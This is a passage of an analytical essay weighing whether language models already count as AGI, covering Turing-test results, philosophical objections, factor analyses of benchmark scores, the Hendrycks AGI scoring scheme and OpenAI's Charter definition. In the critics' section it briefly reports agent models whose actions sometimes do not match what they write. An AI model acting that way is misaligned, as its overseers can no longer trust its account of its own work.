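| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
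| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but few people meet it either |

They think people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the expert tier. That seems right, since most of us have never won an olympiad medal and are still considered generally intelligent.

The fourth step is less secure than the table suggests, because the evidence comes from different systems. The best-known Turing-test result came from GPT-4.5, while one of the gold-medal performances came from an enhanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini. The essay compares models with an individual human because no individual can do everything, so it should also use an individual model. A leading model of 2026 could probably meet the first two tiers by itself, and demonstrating this would repair the argument.

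### The Turing-test study

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how the test works. A judge exchanges text messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Bergen of the Nature essay) ran the Turing test with students and paid online participants in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Their main prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with that prompt, and 36% of the time with a shorter prompt that gave it no character to play.

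If the judges had been unable to tell the model from the human, they would have picked the model as the human about half the time, not 73% of the time. A judge who reversed every guess would have been right 73% of the time, so the conversations did differ in some consistent way, and the judges misread the difference. The result shows that GPT-4.5 fitted the judges' idea of a human better than the human participants did, not that it was more human.

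The prompts matter more for the Nature argument. Prompting GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person doubled its score without adding to its knowledge of mathematics or history. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns users' statements back into questions, scored 23%, slightly above the 21% for GPT-4o, which had no character to play, though nobody thinks ELIZA is the more capable of the two. Scores on a five-minute test of this kind depend heavily on manner, so they are weak evidence of general intelligence, even at the lowest tier. Chen and colleagues don't need this evidence, because their case rests mostly on the expert tier.

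### The survey of AI researchers

Also in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, published a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The survey is compatible with the Turing-test result because Jones and Bergen measured whether judges mistook a model for a person, while the AAAI asked for a forecast about a research strategy. Someone could consistently believe that GPT-4.5 fools most judges for five minutes and that larger models of the same type will never be AGI, especially if she thinks AGI requires continued learning or autonomy. The meaning of "current" in the survey question also depends on when it was asked. A respondent might have taken it to mean pretraining alone, or to include the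 reinforcement learning that companies had recently begun to use for reasoning.

The survey conflicts with the Nature essay's conclusion. Someone who thought existing models were already AGI would hardly call it unlikely that extending the same methods would produce AGI. So most respondents either used a stricter definition than Chen and colleagues or rated the models' abilities lower, and the survey can't show which.

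### Whether behaviour is enough

Those two possibilities correspond to two disputes that people often confuse. One is about whether any behaviour, however impressive, is sufficient for intelligence, and the other is about whether the behaviour of today's models is impressive enough. Rapaport (2026) similarly separates the question of whether language models have passed the Turing test from the question of whether passing would show that they are intelligent. He thinks they may not be intelligent, but that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we consider them intelligent.

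Philosophers have mostly pressed the first dispute. Tim Maudlin did so in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous that quotes the essay at length. The essay informally defines general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Maudlin replies with an old counterexample, which the philosopher Ned Block set out in a well-known version in 1981. It involves a table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible next reply beside each. A program that only looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply would do as well as a person at any task done by typing. Maudlin says nobody would call this program at all intelligent, and that any intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the table.

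The table could never exist, because a chat of only 500 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30, has 30⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. That is more than 10⁷³⁸, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because a definition has to hold for imaginary cases too. He is right about that, and the informal definition fails.

However, Chen and colleagues don't need the definition. They write that we "infer" intelligence in other people from what they say and do, and an inference can be reliable even though an imaginary case would defeat it. Smoke is good evidence of fire, although someone could build a smoke machine. A model that fits in a few hundred gigabytes can't contain a table with a stored reply for every conversation, so it has to work out most of its replies somehow. The question is then whether the way it does this deserves to be called intelligent.

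Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the essay disputes.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the essay's mistake to functionalism, which he describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Philosophers would usually call that behaviourism. Functionalists identify mental states by their causal roles, which include their effects on one another as well as on behaviour. A functionalist can therefore deny that the look-up table is intelligent, since nothing inside it plays the causal role of a belief or a plan. Whether she would say the same about a language model depends on what its network does between input and output.

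### How a system was built as evidence

Maudlin's second argument doesn't depend on imaginary machines and is harder to answer. When a person talks sensibly about chemistry, we also know that she has a human brain, probably went to school, and isn't reading the answers off a phone. These facts are part of our reason for calling her intelligent. He compares this with judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that a nearby factory makes convincing fakes. We know that engineers built language models from vast quantities of human writing, so he thinks the same behaviour from them is weaker evidence of intelligence.

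This challenges the third step of the Nature argument. "The same standard" could mean that the same behaviour must lead to the same verdict, or that the same rule of inference should apply to everyone. Maudlin accepts the rule of considering all the relevant evidence, but says it gives different verdicts for people and machines. So he can reasonably deny that he is biased in favour of humans. He says he would find the inference more plausible for a silicon-based alien that had evolved.

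How much passing a test should count as evidence of general intelligence depends on the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generally intelligent system would pass a certain test 90% of the time and a mere imitator of human text would pass it 60% of the time. Someone who started out undecided, at 50%, should move only to 60% after seeing a pass. If the imitator would pass only 5% of the time, she should move to about 95%. Casual conversation is close to the first kind of test, since an imitator of human text is good at sounding like a person. An unexplained game unlike anything in the training data is much closer to the second. Maudlin's point therefore badly weakens the Turing-test tier, but it doesn't weaken every kind of evidence equally. Chen and colleagues could accept it and rely more on the tests that imitation explains least well.

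Salvaggio's complaint that it is circular "to use the same tests to build and to evaluate the same system" also applies here. If developers train a model to produce what a test rewards, an unintelligent model becomes more likely to pass. This is a problem even though testing something for the purpose it was built for, as bridge inspectors do, is not strictly circular. Salvaggio concedes that the problem matters less for tasks such as coding, because a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

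In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) goes further than Maudlin. He argues that we don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, whereas people designed language models and know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without adding intelligence. He argues that establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

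No physical system could pass that test once people understood well enough how the system worked. If neuroscientists explained every human action in terms of neurons, they would have found out how intelligence works in people, not that nobody was intelligent. People can also know that a model predicts tokens without knowing what it learned to compute in order to predict them. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who dismiss the models as "just next-token predictors" need to give a further justification.

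### Bodies

Chen and colleagues also answer a series of objections, though their critics found several of the answers too quick. One objection is that a general intelligence must have a body. Chen and colleagues attribute this requirement to anthropocentric bias, arguing that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

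Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that this is hard to reconcile with the essay's initial description of AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a *human* can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body. If the list is based on what humans can do, it isn't biased to point out that a machine can't do some of the items. An alien that could communicate only by radio might be intelligent and still not have AGI by the essay's description.

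The simplest answer would be to restrict the list to non-physical tasks from the start, as Morris and colleagues do. Chen and colleagues could also say that "almost all" leaves room for a few gaps. But they can't keep the human list and then remove whatever machines fail at by calling it an accident of human biology, because almost any system could pass a test edited this way.

Will Conner raised a different problem in the same discussion. He says people who insist on embodiment often mean that a general intelligence must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which Hawking did all his life. Hawking also learned about the world as a child with a working body, so his case shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing movement, but not that someone could acquire it without a body. One could reply that the essay is about whether the models have general intelligence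 now, however they got it. A model in a harness can also get plenty of feedback, by running a program and reading the error message or by making a move in a game and seeing what changes.

### Goals

Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task, but argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. In their example, an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent.

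Conner thinks it at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations, and says he would have asked a student for much more argument. *By reasonable standards…* accepts most of the essay but also hesitates on this point. The fullest version of the objection appeared in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. One contributor argues that intelligence is competence in the service of a goal, and that in a truly open-ended situation nobody has specified the goal in advance. On this view, a system that cannot decide what is worth doing is only a versatile tool, and the general intelligence belongs to whoever uses it. The contributor adds that the Oracle is a poor example, since people believed that a god with his own purposes spoke through it.

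The models can already do some of this. Another contributor pointed out that reasoning models set themselves subgoals, keep track of them and go back when they reach a dead end. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, nobody tells the player what counts as winning, so a model that succeeds has worked out the goal for itself. But it hasn't chosen to care about winning. If general intelligence requires choosing one's own final goals, ordinary chatbots lack it.

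But a barrister works toward goals that her clients choose, and nobody credits them with the intelligence in her arguments. Chen and colleagues could say that her case separates skill at pursuing goals from the choice of goals. The objector would answer that she chose to be a barrister. The two sides would then agree about what the models do and disagree about whether "general intelligence" includes autonomy, as it did for Pennachin and Goertzel but does not in the essay.

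### World models

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they would respond to changes. Critics say that language models have only patterns of words. Chen and colleagues answer that a world model requires "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed", and that language models have this ability.

Ali Hasan objected on Daily Nous that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which the essay doesn't address. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room, using a rulebook to choose which symbols to send out in response to those that come in. He could answer perfectly, even when asked what would happen if circumstances differed, without understanding a word. The look-up table raises the same problem more directly. It would answer such questions correctly while representing nothing, yet by the essay's criterion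 it would have a world model.

The Nature essay could again retreat from a definition to evidence, and treat correct answers to enough unfamiliar "what if" questions as a good sign of a world model in any system too small to store all the answers. The question of whether a system has a world model would then be partly empirical. A system that had memorised common routes through a city would give good directions until a street closed, whereas one with an accurate map would find a way round. One contributor to the Leiter discussion cites research for and against the claim that language models build systematic world models.

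Critics there offered two examples of what text leaves out. Gary Smith, a statistician, had asked language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew decent possums but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" attached to a foot. A contributor who works on computer vision thought the mislabeling came from how developers had attached image software to language models, and expected the problem to disappear within one to three years.

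Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, gave the other example. He reports that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges' written opinions cite statutes and precedents, but he thinks some decisions depend on politics or economic policy that the opinions don't mention, so a model trained on the opinions can't learn those reasons. Someone replied that this would be ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a clever newcomer to the courts would make the same mistake. Legal scholars have also published a great deal about judges' unstated reasons, and models have presumably been trained on some of that work.

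### Mistakes and slow learning

Chen and colleagues reply to concerns about hallucination, the confident invention of false information, by saying that it is becoming rarer and that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. Elisa Freschi objected that human and model errors are different, even though the same word is used for both. In her account, a model errs by selecting the wrong statistical correlate, which is why its mistakes can be so unlike a person's.

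Unusual mistakes don't show a lack of general intelligence, because an intelligent alien would presumably make them too. A better objection came from another commenter on Daily Nous, who pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly which questions she is likely to get wrong. If her predictions match her actual errors, people can rely on her answers to the rest. The commenter thought a language model's errors were completely unpredictable, which is probably too strong. Researchers can measure this by checking, for example, whether a model is right about 90% of the time when it gives 90% confidence. Models tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from 2025, did badly on such measures as well as on accuracy. If current models' confidence is still this unreliable, they fall short of human performance in this respect, and pointing out that people make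 mistakes too doesn't answer the objection.

The last contested reply is about learning. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while developers train language models on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Chen and colleagues say that one learner can reach the same level less efficiently than another without being less intelligent. A chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a year.

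They play equally well, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. The example therefore persuades only someone who already thinks intelligence is what a system can do, not how readily it learns. Freschi similarly points out that the gap between an infant and a language model is far larger than tenfold, and suggests that the infant recognises patterns while the model depends on the volume of data. David Duffy replied that learning from much less data doesn't show that the two processes can't be compared.

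Chen and colleagues would do better to separate two kinds of learning. Pretraining is far less efficient than human learning, but a pretrained model often learns quickly from its prompt, and leading models now learn the ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few moves as people do. The models compare much better with people if pretraining is treated as part of how they came to exist, as evolution is for an infant. That comparison is generous to the models, though, because pretraining also supplies what people learn at school.

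### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Gary Marcus, who had answered the 2023 essay, also answered this one, in a short letter to Nature titled *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). He wrote it with Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, and Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version they published online, argues that Chen and colleagues confuse performance on tests with general intelligence, and increasingly good approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself.

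They take up both disputes without clearly separating them. To show that behaviour isn't enough, they cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them. Nobody concludes that the pigeons reasoned as a person would. They also describe a study by Loru and colleagues (2025), including Quattrociocchi, that asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models' ratings often agreed with people's. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm verdicts even if the uncertainty was explicit in the material.

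Both examples are about the second dispute. The pigeons differ from people in what else they can do, and giving them more tasks would reveal this. The models in the news study differed from people in how confident they sounded, which is also behaviour. Chen and colleagues could accept both findings and reply that wider testing is needed, which is the purpose of a cascade of tiers. To show that no behaviour would suffice, the letter would need a case more like Maudlin's table, in which the behaviour matches throughout.

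Their case that the behaviour falls short is stronger. Tests measure narrow skills under controlled conditions, and companies have trained models on the tests or on very similar material. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy of 13, was reported to have passed a Turing test in 2014, although it was much simpler than a modern language model. They cite a study of medical tests in which models kept answering correctly when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes models that pass many behavioural tests but go wrong after small changes, and whose actions as agents sometimes don't match what they write.

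Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given inputs, by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Both outcomes depend on how quickly firms reorganise their work as well as on how able the models are, so small gains don't show that the models lack intelligence. The workplace studies they cite go back to 2023 and don't measure what the models of 2026 do reliably.

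### Which of the critics' claims have dated

The first dispute is conceptual, so no test result will settle it, and Maudlin's objection would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. The second dispute has changed a good deal since February 2026.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that reliable generalisation to new situations remained elusive. When ARC Prize released its games a month later, the leading models scored near zero, which supported this claim, but GPT-6 Astra's results in September did not. Although those results don't establish flexibility in general, one can no longer say without qualification that language models fail in new situations.

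They also wrote that models struggled with long tasks. That claim now needs qualifying, given the large program translation that Genewein and colleagues mention.

In mathematics, they described correct proofs for "isolated open problems", and agreed with Terence Tao that these mostly came from rapid search and recombination of known techniques. A paper quoted in the Leiter discussion was similarly cautious about the problems left by Paul Erdős, saying that the right expert could easily have solved any of those in question and that several supposedly new solutions were already in the literature. The word "isolated" was fair at the time, but in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many had proofs in a form that software can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Whether those proofs recombine known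 techniques is a separate question.

Some of the evidence critics used was already old. One contributor to the Leiter discussion cited accuracy of 2% to 14% on Humanity's Last Exam, but those scores were for models from 2024 and early 2025. Another contributor pointed out that a new generation of models had appeared since.

The complaints about reliability have held up better, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* still supports them. Ordinary chatbots also still largely lack persistent goals, although developers can change this by giving a model a standing task and a harness.

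A remaining objection is to the question in the essay's title. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer might be yes in one sense and no in another. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* reports a proposal in Science to stop treating AI progress as a single ladder towards human level, and to ask instead whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. Chen and colleagues can reply that people are bundles of abilities too, and that we still call them generally intelligent without checking each ability. This is usually safe with people, because someone who is good at one kind of mental work tends to be good at others. Test scores can show whether the same is true of language models.

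## General ability as a pattern in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one mental test usually scored well on others, even when the tests covered very different things. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Two tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that scores rise and fall exactly together.

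Because the correlations are positive, one number per person can summarise a good part of the differences between people. Principal component analysis, a common way to find that number, looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, this first component captures a share of

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

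If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.475, their first principal component explains about 53% of the variance in scores. Psychologists call this component the general factor, or g. Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as the typical range for people.

"General" in this sense describes how scores vary together, not how many abilities someone has or how good they are. If three models scored 2%, 4% and 6% on every test, their scores would show the strongest possible general factor, even though all three got nearly every question wrong. If they all got everything right, there would be no general factor, because their scores wouldn't differ. One model's scores can't show a general factor either, since a correlation needs several test-takers. Finding a general factor therefore can't show that any particular model is an AGI in the other senses of the term.

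Psychologists also disagree about what produces the factor. Spearman thought that every test draws on a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, so scores on two tests will correlate if the tests share some of them. On his view g is a useful summary, like a stock index, and doesn't cause anything.

### A general factor in 591 language models

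Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. The version they later published in a psychology journal uses March 2024 scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models, removed near-copies, and reported their main results for the remaining 591. The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine.

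Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with the 40% to 50% that they cite for people. (The formula above would give about 75%. Their method separates out a second, smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and ignores whatever is peculiar to one test.)

They suggest several reasons why the factor is stronger in models than in people. Models don't get tired or nervous, and the tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, so the scores contained little random error. For the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. None of the tests covered spatial ability, which makes the set less varied than a full intelligence test. But the lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, because even the verbal parts of a standard human test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

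Testing small and large models together probably strengthens the correlations between test scores too. Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, which had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters. Similarly, if a psychologist tested five-year-olds together with adults, almost all the scores would correlate strongly, because the adults would do better at nearly everything.

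Ilić and Gignac call their result "artificial general ability" (AGA) rather than "artificial general intelligence". Krakauer misreports the term as "artificial general achievement". The word "achievement" comes from earlier work by Gignac and Eva Szodorai, who define artificial intelligence partly by success at *novel* tasks. A model that has read thousands of similar questions may be showing what it has learned, as a pupil does in a school exam. Ilić and Gignac chose "ability" because it leaves open whether this is the case. Correlations between test scores can't settle the question alone, since a good school could also produce pupils who do well in every subject.

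### The rise and fall of the factor

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changed as developers changed how they built models. His method has five steps:

1. He made a table of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, with their scores on 14 tests. Only 42% of the cells contain a score, because the newer tests didn't exist when the early models came out and developers often stopped reporting the older tests.
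2. He chose sets of tests on which enough models had complete scores. The main set has 19 models and five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science.
3. He rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread.
4. He calculated the correlations and extracted the components. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variation it captures, counting one test's worth as 1.
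5. He shuffled the scores within each test 10,000 times, and accepted a component only if its eigenvalue exceeded 95% of the corresponding ones from the shuffled data.

The first component captured 90% of the variation. The five eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, and from these we can work out an effective number of dimensions:

(sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues) = 5.03² / 20.39 ≈ 1.24

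This measure would be 5 for five equally important components and 1 for a single component. His reported figure of 1.23 matches the percentages in the same table. So these 19 models differed almost entirely along one line, from worse at everything to better at everything. The five tests also have nearly equal weights in the first component, so a model's position on it is close to a plain average of its rescaled scores.

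He then split the models by release date, using four of the tests:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The first component was 15 times as large as the next one in the second period, but only 1.8 times as large in the last period, which puts the effective number of dimensions in the last period at about 1.9. Krakauer says the ratio rose because all the companies were following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and fell because they began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek R1. He thinks the growing second component separates models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a wide range of facts.

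### Why the fall is weak evidence

The 64% figure comes from only four models, and chance correlations are large in a sample that small. If four test-takers took four unrelated tests, the first component would, on average, capture more than half of the variation. The result is so compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. Krakauer says that his shuffling check can't be applied to this period and that the second factor remains only suggestive.

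A comparison on the five-test set is better evidence. The first component fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. The shuffling check showed that both figures are higher than chance would produce, but it did not test whether they differ from each other. A separate test for a change over time was significant, but he cautions that it reuses nearly all the same models at every step.

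Over longer periods, newer models are better at almost everything, which makes any two tests correlate. To correct for this, he fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and kept only how far each model lay above or below it. The first component across all 19 models then fell from 90% to 77%, which is still a strong general factor, so progress over time doesn't explain all of it. Shared training data might explain some of the rest. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and models that learned more from this shared text might do better on many tests at once.

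Saturated tests alone could have caused the fall. If four models score 95%, 96%, 96% and 97% on school arithmetic, the differences between them are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other tests. The first component would shrink even if the models' underlying abilities were as closely linked as before.

Krakauer also claims that the models' abilities trade off, so that more of one means less of another. After removing the first component from the five tests, he found that 7 of the 10 correlations between what remained were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing a component with nearly equal weights produces this result whatever the models are like. What remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, so if one is above average, others must be below it, and the correlations must average roughly −1/4. The pattern of correlations may still mean something.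 Competition mathematics was positively correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

The firmest conclusion from both studies is that if one language model beats another on one of these tests, it will probably beat it on the rest. It doesn't follow that a model that does well on one test will do well on the others, as people often infer about one another. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on law questions, and 5%, 10% and 15% on remembering last week's conversation. The correlation is perfect, yet all three models have very poor memories. Correlations between models can't reveal a weakness that all the models share, so finding one requires comparing them with people on each ability.

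### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as varied and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who criticized both essays claiming that AGI had arrived, and Kevin McGrew, a leading researcher on the theory of human abilities that the paper uses.

This is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of correlations between tests. It puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities, give each a maximum of 10%, and add up the results:

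| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about buying pens | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
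| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

"A Definition of AGI" calls this profile "jagged". GPT-5 gets full marks in areas where vast training text helps most, such as reading and mathematics, and none for storing new memories. The real profile is probably more jagged than the table suggests, because each ability is capped at 10% and a model gets no extra credit for knowing far more than any educated adult.

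The scores also depend on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but no fixed set of questions, and they expect different people to reach somewhat different totals. Without a fixed set, it is harder for a company to train a model on the exact test, but the difference between, say, 57% and 60% may reflect who did the marking.

### What the average hides

A system that scored 57% on each of the ten abilities would get the same total as GPT-5, but their abilities would differ greatly. For a job in which half the work depends on remembering earlier weeks and the other half draws equally on the other nine abilities, weighting the scores accordingly gives the first system 57% and GPT-5 about 32%.

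Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue more generally in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators can't use a system's average score to predict how it will do on a different mix of tasks. Of two systems with the same average, one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The three researchers recommend measuring how success changes as tasks get harder. They think evaluators can measure generality this way without assuming that an underlying quality called intelligence explains it, much as Thomson didn't rely on mental energy.

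Hendrycks and colleagues mostly agree that an average can hide a serious weakness. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they advise reporting the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. But their overall score is the sum of ten ability scores, so a high score in one ability can offset a low score in another.

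Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build the engine comparison into the calculation. One option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so that a very low score drags down the result. His preferred measure averages over a range of formulas, from the ordinary mean to stricter ones:

| Model | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
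|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

(His ordinary mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.)

These lower figures look more precise than they are. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes its true geometric mean 0%. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth of full marks. Using one-hundredth instead would give a geometric mean of about 39%. He also imagines a future model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary mean would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise to about 54%. A strict formula does show that a serious weakness exists, but the profile of scores also shows where it is.

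GPT-5 scored roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and Fourati points out that his 24% is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is poor support for the measure, because percentages on different tests have no common unit.

### Objections to equal weights

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that a theory of human abilities fixes the list of abilities in advance, so a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable selection of tasks. But evaluators still have to choose the weights and how to adapt human tests to machines, and the same paper says they need to disclose these choices. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

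Equal weights are not fully neutral, because they depend on how the abilities are divided. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total. Merging those three into one and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 65%. The weights within an ability can also be odd. For example, moving a mouse quickly and accurately is worth 1%, half as much as all of calculus.

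Other researchers have started from the same theory and divided it differently. A recent version of the theory lists about 16 broad abilities. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) reduce the ten to two, reasoning in new situations and acquired knowledge, in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, though they are modelling how using AI might affect human thinking, not deciding whether a machine is an AGI. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses five abilities and gives half of the total to sensing and movement. A system that was perfect at every kind of reasoning but had no senses or body would get 50% on that scale. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Choosing the weights therefore means partly taking a side in the earlier dispute about whether a general intelligence needs a body.

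Weights matter less when psychologists compare people, because human abilities correlate. Someone who scores well above average with one reasonable set of weights will usually do so with another. A system with full marks in some abilities and none in others can get almost any total, depending on the weights.

### Newer models and the zero for memory

Fourati also applied his measure to later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but he used 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, so those results can't extend the series that runs from 27% to 57%. The GPT-5 scores date from October 2025, and at least one probably doesn't describe the leading models of 2026. GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback, but models now do well at games that come without instructions, which is a very similar task.

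Whether newer models would still score zero for storing memories depends partly on whether the harness, the software around the model, counts as part of what is being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues describe existing workarounds as "capability contortions" that make a system look more general than it is. For example, developers give a model a very long input to make up for its inability to store memories, or a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view, comparing a test of a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write anything down.

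Some of the example tasks support Krakauer's position, since a model that saves notes could recall a grocery list or the topic of yesterday's conversation. But notes can't replace every kind of learning, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect long inputs to be inadequate for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Researchers can check this prediction, unlike the choice of weights, by giving models longer jobs.

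## Autonomous work and the companies' declarations

Longer jobs are also the obvious way to test a definition of AGI based on work. OpenAI's April 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system qualifies by the work it does, regardless of how it learns or reasons, and that work seems easier to check than whether the system understands anything.

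The first condition is that the system be highly autonomous. Someone could test this by giving it a goal, such as closing a company's monthly accounts, and counting how often a person has to step in before it finishes. A system that did excellent work but needed a fresh instruction every ten minutes would fail. OpenAI doesn't say how many interventions a highly autonomous system may need.

The system must also outperform humans, and beating the median bookkeeper is much easier than beating the best one. A fair test would give the same jobs to the system and to people who do them for a living, and compare cost and speed as well as quality. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Goertzel has been using GPT-6 Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. Goertzel thinks it lacks a creative spark. But under the Charter's definition,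 doing the same work faster could count as outperforming him.

"Most" is harder to define, because the Charter doesn't specify whether to measure work by wages or by number of workers. In a hypothetical economy of 60 carers and builders earning £25,000 each and 40 office workers earning £50,000 each, a system that outperformed every office worker and nobody else would cover 57% of the work by wages but only 40% by number of workers. The Charter also doesn't exclude physical work.

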